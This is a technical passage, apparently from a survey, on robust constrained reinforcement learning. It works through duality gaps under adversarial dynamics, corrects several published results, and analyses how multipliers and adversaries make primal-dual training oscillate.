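This curve bends upwards, since raising the budget from 16/9 to 17/9 adds 0.245 to the reward, and raising it by the same amount again, to 2, adds 0.3. A multiplier applies the same penalty to every unit of cost, so it can only represent a straight line on or above the curve. The lowest such line at d = 17/9 joins the two ends of the curve. Its slope is 27/11, the λ found above, and its height at 17/9 is 19/11. The duality gap with two adversaries is the vertical distance from the curve to this line at d = 17/9.

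With one known model, the curve can't bend upwards, because averaging the visit frequencies of two policies reaches every point on the line between them. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same idea, with the signs reversed because it minimises. Drawing one of two policies at random makes the optimal value convex in the allowed risk, and strong duality follows. Strong duality can fail because of the type of constraint as well as uncertain dynamics. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that a gap can appear when the constraint limits the highest cost along a trajectory, which isn't linear in visit frequencies, instead of the total.

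Some robust problems keep strong duality. If one model is worst for both reward and cost under every policy, the robust problem is the ordinary problem for that model. Examples are the wet floor in the warehouse and the setting that Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) solve most fully in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*. At each step their adversary may redirect a fixed share β of the probability to any state, including a fail state that the agent can never leave and where it earns no reward and no credit towards its constraints. Sending the agent there is the worst outcome for every objective, so robustness only shortens the horizon by lowering the discount factor from γ to γ(1 − β).

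### What the single-adversary dual measures

The value of 17/9 also has a general meaning. For a fixed λ, the agent and the Lagrangian adversary play an unconstrained game over the single reward r − λc. If the uncertainty set is compact, convex and rectangular, a standard result for robust decision processes is that this game has the same value whichever of the two moves first. The adversary can therefore move ahead of the agent at no cost to either. Now the multiplier and the adversary both precede the agent, and for any one model the agent and the multiplier can also change places, because a single model has no gap. The dual value is then

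min over p of [ the highest reward within the budget when the dynamics are known to be p ].

This is what the agent could guarantee if it knew the dynamics before choosing a policy. In the example, an informed agent picks the q that makes its cost exactly 17/9, and earns 17/9 whatever p is. A robust agent has to set q high enough for an unreliable off switch, so it earns less than an informed agent would when the switch works well. Not knowing p lowers what the agent can guarantee by 17/90, or about 0.189.

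This gap requires both robustness and the budget. Without the budget, the agent avoids a1 and earns 2 in either order. With the budget but a known p, the value is 17/9 in either order.

### The published counterexample and its correction

Ma and colleagues proved that robust constrained problems can have a non-zero duality gap, and they describe their two-state problem as the first theoretical example of one. With the parameters used here, and with ρ for the threshold that their second reward has to reach, their formulas become

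primal value = 2 − 3ρ / (1 + ρ)

dual value = 2 − 27ρ / 11.

At ρ = 1/9, which matches the budget of 17/9, they give 1.7 and 19/11, the same values as above for two separate adversaries.

Ma and colleagues report a duality gap of 21/22 at a threshold of ρ = 1. This threshold is far above the attainable maximum of 2/9, and their expression for the best policy would have the agent choose a1 with probability 8. The gap also has the wrong sign, because their formulas give a primal value of 1/2 and a dual value of −5/11, and under weak duality the primal value can't exceed the dual value. Both values are actually minus infinity at this threshold, because the constraint can't be met and the multiplier can grow without bound.

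The theorem survives the correction. Subtracting the two formulas gives

dual − primal = 3ρ(2 − 9ρ) / (11(1 + ρ)),

which is positive for every threshold strictly between 0 and 2/9. At ρ = 1/9 it is 3/110, or about 0.027. That is under 2% of the true optimum, so the printed figure greatly exaggerates how large the gap is in this problem. One small example says little about its size elsewhere.

### Choosing a policy by coin flip

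No fixed q achieves the value of 19/11, but an agent can achieve it by flipping a fair coin before each run. On heads it chooses a1 whenever it is in s0, and on tails it never does.

| | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heads: always a1 | 16/11 ≈ 1.455 | 16/9 ≈ 1.778 |
| Tails: never a1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 19/11 ≈ 1.727 | 17/9 ≈ 1.889 |

The average cost equals the budget in the worst case, and the average reward is 0.027 higher than the best fixed q can guarantee. The guarantee holds even if the adversary sees the result of the coin flip, because each row is computed with the worst p for that policy.

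Flipping the coin at every step gives the policy q = 0.5. It also stays within the budget, with a worst-case cost of 1.882, but its worst-case reward is only 1.684. Flipping once per run does better because the fixed q it matches changes with p. At p = 0.75 it has the same average cost as q = 8/17, so it just meets the budget. At p = 0.25 it has the same average reward as q = 8/19, which is less cautious and earns more. No fixed q can equal both values. With a single known p, flipping once per run has no advantage, since some fixed q always matches it.

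Zhang and colleagues use this device to prove strong duality. Their policy class consists of probability distributions over finitely many deterministic policies. The agent draws one policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout. They define the value of the mixture as the average of each policy's own worst-case value. This makes worst-case reward and cost linear in the drawing probabilities, a property that was lost with the introduction of the uncertainty set. Strong duality then follows if some mixture strictly satisfies the constraint.

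In the two-state example, the class contains every mixture of "always a1" and "never a1". If the agent chooses "always a1" with probability α, the worst-case cost is 2 − 2α/9 and the worst-case reward is 2 − 6α/11. The budget requires α ≥ 1/2, so the best mixture has α = 1/2, and the primal and dual values are both 19/11.

This result doesn't contradict Ma and colleagues, whose agent may randomise at each step but has to use the same probabilities throughout. They object that Zhang and colleagues have redefined the problem, and the new class does exclude q = 8/17. But in this example it also contains a better policy, so the change is more than the restriction Ganguly and colleagues describe. The coin amounts to one bit of memory, which a fixed q lacks.

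Whether a designer should accept the better mixture depends on what the cost measures. When the coin lands tails, the agent incurs a cost of 2 under every model, so half of all runs exceed the budget by design. That may be acceptable if the cost is energy use averaged over many deliveries. It is hard to defend if the cost represents injuries and anyone can see, after the toss, that today's policy is the unsafe one.

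### Slater's condition

Most proofs of strong duality also assume Slater's condition, which requires some policy to keep its cost below the budget by a positive margin ζ. Bossens and Nitanda assume a version for the robust problem, in which for every p in the uncertainty set there is a policy with a margin of at least ζ. They state that this condition implies a zero duality gap.

The two-state example is a counterexample to that statement. The policy "always a1" has a cost of at most 16/9 under every p, so this single policy provides a margin of at least 1/9 for all models. The uncertainty set is also convex and rectangular, as Bossens and Nitanda require. Yet the gap is 3/110 with two adversaries and 17/90 with the single Lagrangian adversary that they use. Their analysis also assumes that runs can start in every state, but the counterexample still holds under that assumption. If runs start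 in s1 with a small probability ε, reward and cost are both multiplied by 1 − ε/2, and after scaling the budget to match, the gap shrinks only by the same factor.

The paper's statement is correct for each model p separately, and its wording fits that case because it lets the policy depend on p. For a single constraint and a convex rectangular set of models, this dependence does not matter. If every model has a policy with margin ζ, then one policy has that margin under all models, because the agent and a cost adversary can swap the order of their moves. However, even a margin shared by all models does not guarantee a zero duality gap.

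Bossens and Nitanda prove a convergence rate of 1/T, where T is the number of iterations, for exact gradients and no entropy term. They describe this as convergence to the optimal robust Lagrangian. But in the example at λ = 1, every policy has the optimal Lagrangian, including "never a1", which is over budget everywhere. A policy with a small error in the Lagrangian can therefore still be unsafe.

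Slater's condition still keeps the multiplier finite. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that the optimal λ for the dual problem with separate worst cases is at most 2 / (ζ(1 − γ)). In the example this bound is 36, well above the actual value of 27/11. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) derives a similar explicit bound for an ordinary constrained problem, where Slater's condition also guarantees strong duality.

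### Are multiplier methods inapplicable?

Primal-dual methods adjust a policy and a multiplier together. In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call these methods "not applicable" to robust constrained problems because those problems lack strong duality. The stronger claim by Ganguly and colleagues (2026), discussed in the previous section, depends on merging two worst cases into one adversary.

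The example partly supports this. Merging the adversaries does harm, raising the dual value from 1.727 to 1.889, but keeping them separate still leaves a duality gap of 0.027.

A dual value above the optimum is still a valid upper bound, so "inapplicable" is too strong. A designer can use the bound to judge a policy found by any method. The policy q = 0.5 stays within the budget and guarantees 1.684, so the bound of 1.727 shows that it is at most 0.043 below the best fixed q, even if the best q is unknown. The single-adversary dual would show only that the shortfall is at most 0.205. Computing such a bound requires finding the agent's best response at the chosen λ, and a search that stops at a local optimum will give a D(λ) that is too low. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) shows that such local optima exist.

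Ma and colleagues note that a primal-dual algorithm may still converge to the best policy when there is a gap. The result depends partly on which policy the algorithm keeps. Suppose that, in the example, two separate adversaries compute exact worst cases and the agent gives its exact best response in every round. While λ is below 27/11, the agent never chooses a1, its worst-case cost is 1/9 over budget, and λ rises. Above 27/11, the agent always chooses a1, the cost is 1/9 under budget, and λ falls by the same amount. Over a long run, each policy appears in about half the rounds.

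Zhang and colleagues' algorithm returns a uniform mixture of the policies from all rounds, which in this case approaches the fair coin and its reward of 1.727. They ran it for 25 rounds on a simulated car-racing task and reached a duality gap below 0.01. A program that keeps only the final policy gets one of the two extremes, either a policy that exceeds the budget under every model or one that guarantees 1.455, although a fixed q can guarantee 1.7.

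## The training loop and the limits on the adversary

The players in the previous section found exact best responses in every round. Training programs instead take small steps based on sampled runs. How a program takes these steps determines how fast the adversary can move and what keeps it inside the uncertainty set.

### Recomputing the worst dynamics

Russel and colleagues' algorithm, robust constrained policy gradient (RCPG), represents the policy by a list of adjustable numbers θ, such as neural network weights. In the sign convention used here, it handles each run as follows.

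1. Draw a starting state.
2. At each time step t, sample an action from the policy. Find the permitted transition probabilities with the lowest expected future reward, and draw the next state from them.
3. When the run ends, work through it backwards to get the discounted reward and cost from each step onwards: G_t = r_t + γG_{t+1} and H_t = c_t + γH_{t+1}.
4. Update the policy: θ ← θ + η (G_t − λH_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t).
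5. Update the multiplier: λ ← λ + η′ (H_t − d), keeping it at zero or above.

Moving θ along the gradient ∇log π makes the sampled action more likely, so the policy update pushes hardest towards actions followed by a high G − λH. The multiplier's step size η′ has to shrink faster than η so that the policy has time to settle before λ changes much.

Finding the worst probabilities takes little computation because the uncertainty set is an L1 ball, which caps the total absolute difference from the nominal distribution at ψ. Moving probability m from one state to another changes two entries by m each, which adds 2m to the difference, so the adversary can move at most ψ/2 in total. It does the most damage by taking that probability from the next states with the highest values and giving it all to the one with the lowest.

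Suppose the warehouse robot may enter one of three aisles next, and ψ is 0.5.

| Next state | Future reward | Nominal probability | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisle A | 30 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Aisle B | 25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Aisle C | 10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

The program sorts the aisles by future reward and adds 0.25 of probability to aisle C. It takes 0.20 of this from aisle A, which leaves A with none, and the remaining 0.05 from aisle B. The expected future reward falls from 21.5 to 16.75. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes the reverse procedure, which finds the best case. In that procedure, one state receives all the moved probability, and at most one state loses only part of its probability.

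Sorting S next states takes about S log S operations and needs an estimated value for each state, including those the run never reaches. Bossens notes that this requires a table of values or, preferably, a critic, a second network that learns to predict future reward or cost from a given state.

The signs in the 2020 listing are inconsistent, so it isn't safe to copy as printed. The paper minimises a cost, but the listing selects the dynamics with the lowest future cost and then moves the policy towards higher cost. Treating the cost as a reward corrects both steps but leaves the penalty term with the wrong sign. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (Russel, Benosman and Van Baar, 2021) restates the algorithm with rewards to be maximised and makes the signs of the updates consistent.

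The 2020 listing also appears to update λ at every step of the backward pass, using the cost from that step onwards. The budget applies to the cost of the whole run, but less cost remains near the end, so these late updates pull λ down. With 100 steps, γ = 0.99 and the same cost at every step, the increases and decreases in λ cancel out only when the cost of the whole run is about 70% over budget. The 2021 version avoids this by updating λ with the cost of the whole run.

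### How much freedom the data leave

Both RCPG and Bossens's algorithm use the formula for ψ from the background section, in which n counts the observations of a state and action. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of random samples can stray from its true mean. For each state-action pair, the true dynamics lie outside the set with probability at most δ/(SA). Summing over all SA pairs, the probability that this happens for any of them is at most δ.

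Russel and colleagues call δ the confidence level and set it to 0.9. But δ is the probability of failure in the formula, so this guarantees only 10% confidence. Correcting the mistake increases the radius only slightly, because δ appears inside a logarithm. With ten states, four actions and 100 observations per state-action pair, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.1 increases the radius from 0.46 to 0.51.

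Knowledge of the task can shrink the set much more. Bossens's grid worlds have 25 cells, but a single move can end only in the current cell or one of its four neighbours. The factor 2^S in the formula can therefore be 2^5 instead of 2^25, which reduces the radius by about a third.

Bossens also gives every state-action pair one imaginary observation, spread evenly over the possible next states. At n = 1 the radius is about 4.6, but no two distributions can differ by more than 2, so the adversary can choose any dynamics for a pair that the data never cover. The radius starts to restrict the adversary at about six observations.

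The data come from an agent that acts at random, so the adversary has the most freedom in places that agent seldom reaches. In one grid world, 100 runs of data gave radii between 0.25 and 0.7, which let the adversary shift between 12.5 and 35 percentage points of probability. In the other, 10,000 runs gave radii between 0.03 and 0.085, which let it shift at most about 4 points.

### A learned adversary

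The sorted list can make the dynamics change abruptly. If aisles B and C had nearly equal values at the bottom of the list, a small change in the critic could reverse their order and send all the moved probability to the other aisle. Bossens points out that if the critic wrongly rates one state as the worst, RCPG sends the agent there too often from every state and action. Bossens also attributes oscillations in training to these abrupt changes.

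Adversarial RCPG, which Bossens proposes, replaces the list with a neural network whose weights φ determine a distribution p_φ(s′ | s, a) over next states. The program fits this network to the nominal model before training, so the agent first learns in ordinary conditions, which the adversary then gradually makes harder.

Two theorems give the directions in which the networks should move. Write W(s) for V_r(s) − λV_c(s), the combined value of starting in state s, and W(s, a) for the same value when the first action is a. The policy gradient theorem is

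∇_θ W(s₀) ∝ E[ W(s_t, a_t) · ∇_θ log π(a_t | s_t) ].

The agent raises the combined value by making actions more likely in proportion to the combined value that follows them. The proof treats r − λc as a single reward, which is possible because reward and cost have the same discount factor. It then proceeds as in the usual policy gradient theorem.

The theorem for the adversary is

∇_φ W(s₀) = Σ_t E[ W(s_{t+1}) · ∇_φ log p_φ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) ],

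where t runs over the steps of the run. The adversary is like an agent whose action is the choice of the next state. It moves against this gradient, which makes next states with a low combined value more likely. Only the value of the next state appears, because the reward and cost of the current step depend on the agent's action and not on where it leads.

This theorem covers runs of fixed length without discounting. Bossens and Nitanda derive a version for discounted runs of unlimited length, with r − λc + γW(s′) in place of W(s_{t+1}). If reward and cost don't depend on the next state, the added r − λc averages to zero and affects only the noise in the estimate. Both theorems hold the other players fixed, so they don't show that the players will converge when all of them train.

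To compare the speeds of the two adversaries, take the earlier example in which the robot may enter aisle A, with a combined value of 18 at λ = 2, or aisle B, with 21. Suppose each has a probability of 0.5. If the adversary stores one adjustable number per aisle and turns these into probabilities with a softmax, an average update with a step size of 0.001 makes aisle A about 0.04 percentage points more likely. The sorted-list adversary, with a radius of 0.5, makes it 25 percentage points more likely in one step.

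### The adversary's own multiplier

A gradient step can carry the adversary outside the uncertainty set. Adversarial RCPG discourages this with a second multiplier, μ, which is a price on deviating too far from the nominal model. After each run the program goes back through the steps and updates four variables:

θ ← θ + η · W_t · ∇log π(a_t | s_t)

λ ← λ + η′ · (V_c − d)

φ ← φ − η · ( W_{t+1} · ∇log p_φ(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + μ · ∇D )

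μ ← μ + η′ · ( ‖p_φ(s_t, a_t) − p̄(s_t, a_t)‖₁ − ψ(s_t, a_t) )

Here W_t is the combined value estimated from step t, the double bars stand for the total absolute difference, and both multipliers stay at zero or above. D is the average amount by which the adversary exceeds the permitted radius, counting pairs inside their radius as zero. The game still has three players, since μ only enforces a limit within the adversary's problem, but the program now learns two networks and two multipliers.

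The program computes D on a fresh random batch of state-action pairs rather than on the pairs the agent has just visited. This matters because the adversary controls where the agent goes. Suppose the adversary exceeds the radius by 0.4 in state X and stays within it in state Y, and the agent spends half its time in each. The average excess over visited states is then 0.2. The adversary could cut this to 0.04 by sending the agent to Y nine times out of ten, without deviating any less in X. On random pairs, X counts as much as Y however rarely the agent goes there, so the adversary can lower the penalty only by deviating less.

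The update of μ does use the visited pairs. Bossens considers this safe because the adversary's gradient doesn't include its effect on μ, and because frequently visited pairs then have more influence on μ. But a single μ covers all pairs, so a deviation above the limit in one state can be offset by a deviation below it in another. If the radius is 0.3 in two equally visited states and the deviations are 0.5 and 0.1, μ has no net tendency to rise, although the first state is well over its limit. The uncertainty set is therefore a soft limit. Bossens reports that the adversary stayed within it in the experiments, but offers no proof. If the adversary goes outside the set, training becomes more pessimistic than the designer intended.

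The step sizes also depart from the theory. Both networks start with a step size of 0.001 and both multipliers with 0.0001. All four shrink by the same factor, to about 1/225 of their starting values after 5,000 runs. The multiplier's step size therefore stays at a tenth of the policy's, whereas the usual convergence proofs require this ratio to approach zero. Bossens chose these values by tuning and says they correspond only loosely to the theory.

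With such small steps, λ depends heavily on its starting value. If the cost stayed 10 above the budget for all 5,000 runs, one update per run would raise λ by only about 0.12. The listing updates λ at every step of the backward pass, so with 200 steps per run λ would rise by about 24, still far below the cap of 500. Bossens gave μ the same starting values as λ. He chose the higher one, 50, for the inventory task because the agent there can meet the constraint from the start, while in the grid worlds it first has to find a path to the goal.

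### Several steps for each player

In the loop that Bossens and Nitanda propose, the adversary also starts at the nominal model, but the players take turns in blocks. Each round has the following order:

1. Take several policy steps with the dynamics and λ fixed.
2. Take several adversary steps with the policy and λ fixed.
3. Sample new runs with the updated policy and dynamics, estimate the cost, and update λ once.

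The policy and adversary steps use mirror descent, a gradient method that subtracts a penalty for moving far from the current point and measures distance in a way that suits the object. For policies, Bossens and Nitanda use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With the step size they prescribe, and in the sign convention used here, each policy step reduces to

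π_new(a | s) ∝ π_k(a | s) · exp( Q(s, a) / α ),

where π_k is the policy at the start of the round, Q(s, a) is the estimated combined value of taking action a, including the penalties for later steps, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Every step in the block starts again from π_k with a better estimate of Q. More steps therefore make the update more accurate but don't take the policy any further.

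The theory requires a very large α. For a single constraint and a multiplier step size of 1, α is 2γ²/(1 − γ)³, or about 1.96 million at γ = 0.99. If two actions differ in value by 100, the discounted total of a reward of 1 at every step, one round changes their relative odds by only about 0.005%.

The practical version starts with α at 1, doubles it by the halfway point and increases it further towards the end, so that the policy changes less and less. Such small changes would leave the agent unable to adapt if the adversary changed strategy late in training, which can happen when a constraint starts or stops being binding and λ changes sharply. The program therefore resets α to 1 whenever an update moves one of the adversary's parameters by more than half its maximum distance from the nominal value.

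Each adversary step searches only within the uncertainty set, so this loop doesn't need μ. In the experiments, the adversary consists of a few numbers. On the cart-pole task, in which a moving cart has to balance a pole, these are four scaling factors that change the simulator's predictions of the next position and angle by up to 0.5% and of the two speeds by up to 5%. The factors are the same in every state, so the set fails the rectangularity check from the background section, although the convergence proofs assume a rectangular set.

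### The augmented multiplier

Bossens and Nitanda replace the usual multiplier update with

λ ← max( λ + η_λ (V_c − d), −η_λ (V_c − d) ),

and in the next round the agent and the adversary weight the cost by λ + η_λ (V_c − d) instead of λ. The added term responds at once to the latest cost, while λ itself accumulates over rounds.

Suppose λ is 2, the step size η_λ is 1 and the policy's cost is 3 under budget. The ordinary update sets λ to 0. The augmented update sets it to 3, but the weight on cost is 3 − 3 = 0, the same as under the ordinary update. If the next policy is 1 over budget, the ordinary multiplier rises to 1. The augmented multiplier rises to 4 and the weight on cost to 4 + 1 = 5, which gives the agent a much stronger incentive to cut its cost.

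This faster response doesn't help if the adversary never shows the agent the costly dynamics. In the warehouse example, the adversary spins the wheels at λ = 2, which puts the cost 5 under budget. The augmented update then sets λ to 5, but the weight is 5 − 5 = 0, so the adversary keeps spinning the wheels even though λ is above the level of about 2.27 that would normally make it switch to the brakes. In every later round, λ stays at 5 and the weight stays at zero.

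The number of steps the adversary needs also depends on the kind of multiplier. With the ordinary multiplier, the bound given earlier grows in proportion to 1 + λ, so raising λ from 1 to 500 multiplies it by about 250. At γ = 0.99, the bound for coming within 1 of the lowest Lagrangian is at least 80,000 steps when λ = 1 and at least 20 million when λ = 500.

For the augmented multiplier, the factor is 1 + λ + η_λ/(1 − γ). With η_λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this is 102 at λ = 1 and 601 at λ = 500, so the bound grows only about sixfold. This slow growth is a limited advantage, because the augmented bound is 51 times the ordinary one at λ = 1 and still slightly higher at λ = 500.

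These are worst-case bounds, and an adversary with few parameters may need far fewer steps. The experiments used 10 or 20 updates per block, multiplied by a scaling factor. On cart-pole, the adversary learned from runs of at most 10 steps, while the agent's runs lasted up to 100. A disturbance that topples the pole only after the tenth step would therefore have appeared harmless in the adversary's training runs.

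*Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead uses one policy step and a limited number of adversary steps per round. According to its analysis, which assumes exact gradients, coming within ε of the optimum takes a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε) and a total number of gradient evaluations proportional to (log(1/ε))². A later section discusses whether the convergence rates for loops with a multiplier cover the whole game.

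### When the adversary applies forces

An adversary that acts through probabilities is limited because they can't exceed 1, but the force an adversary applies to a robot has no built-in limit. If the adversary's only objective is to lower the reward, its gradient keeps pointing towards larger forces, because a harder push usually does more damage. *Taming the Adversary* reports that the disturbances then come to dominate training, and the agent can't improve because nothing it tries works. A cap on the force stops the growth, but the adversary may then always push with the maximum force, which gives the agent little practice with milder disturbances.

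The remedy in *Taming the Adversary* is to charge the adversary for force through the objective itself. The game has only two players, with no cost budget and no multiplier. Let J₁ be the total discounted loss, which the agent minimises, and J₂ the total discounted squared force. The objective is the ratio J₁/J₂, or equivalently its logarithm, which the adversary maximises. The gradients of the logarithm are

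agent: ∇_θ J₁ / J₁

adversary: ∇_φ J₁ / J₁ − ∇_φ J₂ / J₂.

The adversary gains from a harder push only if the loss grows by a larger percentage than the squared force. If a change in its behaviour raises the squared force by 10%, it pushes harder when the loss rises by 15% and eases off when the loss rises by only 5%. For the agent, the ratio changes the length of each step but not its direction. This is an approximation, because the method neglects how the agent's behaviour affects which states the adversary responds to, and hence J₂.

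With the pure ratio J₁/J₂, however, the adversary can do best by pushing as gently as possible, from which the agent learns nothing. Suppose the loss J₁ is a + bJ₂, where a is the loss with no disturbance. The ratio is then b + a/J₂, which rises without limit as the force shrinks. The implementation avoids this by adding 1 to each denominator in the gradients. The adversary then in effect maximises (J₁ + 1)/(J₂ + 1), which rises with the force whenever b is greater than a + 1.

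The ratio makes the most difference on real robots, which respond less smoothly. Suppose a pole stays upright without a push, falls under a moderate one, and falls slightly faster under a strong one.

| Push | Squared force J₂ | Loss J₁ | (J₁ + 1) / (J₂ + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 12 | 2.6 |
| Strong | 9 | 13 | 1.4 |

An adversary that maximises the loss picks the strong push. With the ratio as its objective, it picks the moderate push, which is just enough to topple the pole and which the agent has a better chance of learning to resist. The experiments in *Taming the Adversary* still capped the force at 2.5 units for a single pendulum and 5 for a double one, so they don't show that the ratio can replace a cap.

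Adding a budget would mean replacing J₁ with −V_r + λV_c. Because the gradient is divided by J₁, a larger λ would not enlarge the adversary's steps just by scaling up the objective. But the logarithm needs J₁ to be positive, and −V_r + λV_c is usually negative in a task with positive rewards and a small λ. *Taming the Adversary* leaves negative losses to future work.

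## Why the training oscillates

The three players often fail to settle. Recorded cost swings above and below the budget, λ swings with it, and the quality of the final policy depends on when training stops. One reason is that the multiplier adds up past overruns and so responds late, which can happen in any constrained problem. The adversary can add to the oscillation because the worst-case disturbance it chooses can change abruptly when a value estimate changes slightly, and because its objective changes with λ if it attacks the Lagrangian.

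### A multiplier that responds late

The warehouse robot from the background section shows the delay without any adversary. On a dry floor, fast driving earns 50 at a cost of 14, slow driving earns 40 at a cost of 8, and the budget is 10. If the robot drives fast with probability f, its cost is 8 + 6f, and the slope of L with respect to f is 10 − 6λ. In each round the agent takes a gradient step and the multiplier then responds to the new cost:

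f ← f + 0.01 (10 − 6λ)

λ ← λ + 0.04 (V_c − 10)

Starting from f = 1/2 and λ = 5/3, training goes round in a cycle of about 52 rounds.

| Round | Cost | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.0 | 1.67 |
| 13 | 10.1 | 2.00 |
| 26 | 9.0 | 1.67 |
| 39 | 9.9 | 1.33 |
| 52 | 11.0 | 1.65 |

At round 13 the cost is almost back at the budget, but λ has been rising and is now at its highest, so the agent keeps reducing the cost well below the budget. At round 39 λ is at its lowest, just as the cost is about to exceed the budget again.

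Control engineers know this pattern. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* that the usual multiplier update is integral control, in which the correction is a running total of past errors. In their robot simulations, cost and λ oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, as in the table.

Whether the swings die out depends on the curvature of reward and cost. Building on a 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, Stooke and colleagues treat the policy's parameters θ as moving continuously. In the sign convention used here, they obey

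θ″ + Aθ′ + η (V_c − d) ∇V_c = 0, with A = −∇²V_r + λ∇²V_c.

This equation also describes a swinging weight, with A as the friction. If A is positive definite, meaning it slows movement in every direction, training settles at a solution that meets the constraint. In the warehouse, reward and cost are both linear in f, so A is zero and the oscillation is not damped.

### The cycle by hand

In the two-state example, we can compute the multiplier's updates by hand if the agent and a single Lagrangian adversary play exact best responses. We use a step size of 0.9 and start at λ = 0.95.

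| Round | λ | Agent's q | Recorded cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 2 | +0.1 |
| 2 | 1.05 | 1 | 16/9 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0 | 2 | +0.1 |

When λ is below 1, the agent never leaves s0. Its cost of 2 is 1/9 over the budget of 17/9, so λ rises by 0.9/9 = 0.1, from 0.95 to 1.05. When λ is above 1, the agent always tries to leave. Even with the adversary at p = 0.75, the cost drops to 16/9, which is 1/9 under budget, so λ returns to 0.95.

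The rounds alternate forever between the same two extremes as with two separate adversaries. The average cost equals the budget exactly, but no round produces the best robust policy, q = 8/17.

The training oscillates because the constrained optimum is a randomised policy, whereas the best response to a fixed λ is deterministic except at a tie. Smaller steps don't stop the oscillation. With a step size of 0.009 and a start at λ = 0.9995, λ moves by only 0.001 per round, but the policy still jumps between q = 0 and q = 1, because the best response flips at λ = 1 however close λ stays to that value. Removing the adversary doesn't stop it either. If the agent knows that p is 0.5, always trying to leave has a cost of 1.6, so λ rises by 0.1 in some rounds and falls by 0.26 in others, and the agent stays put in 13 of every 18 rounds.

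### A small change in a value estimate

An adversary that recomputes the worst dynamics from a sorted list also adds jumps. In the three-aisle example from the previous section, the nominal probabilities are 0.20 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.30 for C, and a reward adversary may move 0.25 of probability. We assume that the critic's estimates of future reward are 30 for A, 10.1 for B and 10.0 for C, and that the future costs are 3 in B and 9 in C.

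C has the lowest estimate, so the adversary gives it a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45. Expected future cost is 6.3. When the estimate for B falls from 10.1 to 9.9, the adversary raises B's probability to 0.75 and lowers C's to 0.25. Expected future reward barely changes, from 10.05 to 9.93, but expected future cost drops to 4.5. If the cost limit is 5, λ starts to fall, although neither the policy nor the warehouse has changed.

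The evidence for Bossens's view that such jumps cause the oscillations is suggestive but not conclusive. In one grid world, the sorted-list algorithms oscillated while the learned adversary trained smoothly with the same multiplier settings, so the multiplier's delay can't be the whole explanation there. In the other grid world, all the algorithms trained smoothly, but that task had a smaller uncertainty set and shorter runs. The jumps aren't always harmful. In the inventory task, a sorted-list algorithm scored best in testing. Bossens attributes this to the fact that any stock level can follow any other, so excess visits to one state matter less.

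### A moving target

With a Lagrangian adversary, the recorded cost can also jump because λ has crossed a threshold. This effect appears in the two-state example when the agent starts at q = 0.3 with λ just above 1 and takes small gradient steps on q, while the adversary still responds exactly.

1. The adversary sets p = 0.75, which makes the cost 1.928. This is over budget, so λ rises, and the agent raises q.
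2. Once q passes 8/17, the cost is within budget and λ comes back down. It reaches 1 when q is about 0.64.
3. As λ drops below 1, the adversary switches to p = 0.25. The recorded cost falls from 1.85 to 1.61 with no change in the policy, which drives λ down faster. The agent now gains from staying in s0 and lowers q to 0.
4. At q = 0 the cost is 2, so λ climbs past 1 again, and the next swing takes q up to about 0.92.

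From then on, q swings between 0 and 0.92. If p had been fixed at 0.5, q would have swung only between about 0.17 and 0.30 from the same start. The turning points don't depend on the step sizes, as long as the steps are small and λ stays above zero.

The oscillation grows because, when the adversary switches, the value of q at which cost equals the budget drops from 8/17 to 8/51. For any q between these values, λ rises if it is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

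### Averages and the last policy

There is a simple reason why average cost behaves so much better than any single policy. Each round adds η(V_c − d) to λ, so over T rounds

average of V_c − d ≤ (λ_T − λ_0) / (ηT).

The change in λ gives only an upper bound on the average cost overrun, because the floor at zero can only raise λ. If λ rises from 0 to 5 in 1,000 rounds with η = 0.05, the average cost is at most 0.1 over budget, even if individual policies exceeded the budget by much more.

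Researchers call this kind of result convergence of averages. Last-iterate convergence is the stronger property that the policy at the end of training approaches the optimum. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, note that guarantees for methods that adjust a policy and a multiplier together typically cover only a mixture, which draws one of the policies from training at random. The program has to store all of these policies, and the constraint holds only on average over the draw, so the policy that runs may violate it badly. Averaging the policies' action probabilities gives a single policy, but it isn't equivalent to the mixture, because it in effect draws a new policy at every step instead of once per run.

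With a Lagrangian adversary, the mixture of policies from training can exceed the budget even when the average recorded cost meets it, because the inequality applies only to recorded cost. In the swing between q = 0 and q = 0.92, λ returns to its starting point in every cycle, so recorded cost averages exactly 17/9. But the program recorded part of that cost at p = 0.25. At p = 0.75 the same policies have a higher cost, and their mixture exceeds the budget.

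One way to get a usable last policy is to add a bonus for randomness to the reward, with a weight τ. The best response then changes smoothly with λ instead of flipping, so some value of λ yields the randomised policy needed to meet the budget. The bonus also shifts the solution slightly. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports an experiment in which the plain method was still oscillating at the end and its last policy violated the constraint. A version with regularisation of this kind damped the oscillation and met the constraint, but earned slightly less reward. An "optimistic" version, which extrapolates from recent gradients, hardly oscillated and reached the highest reward.

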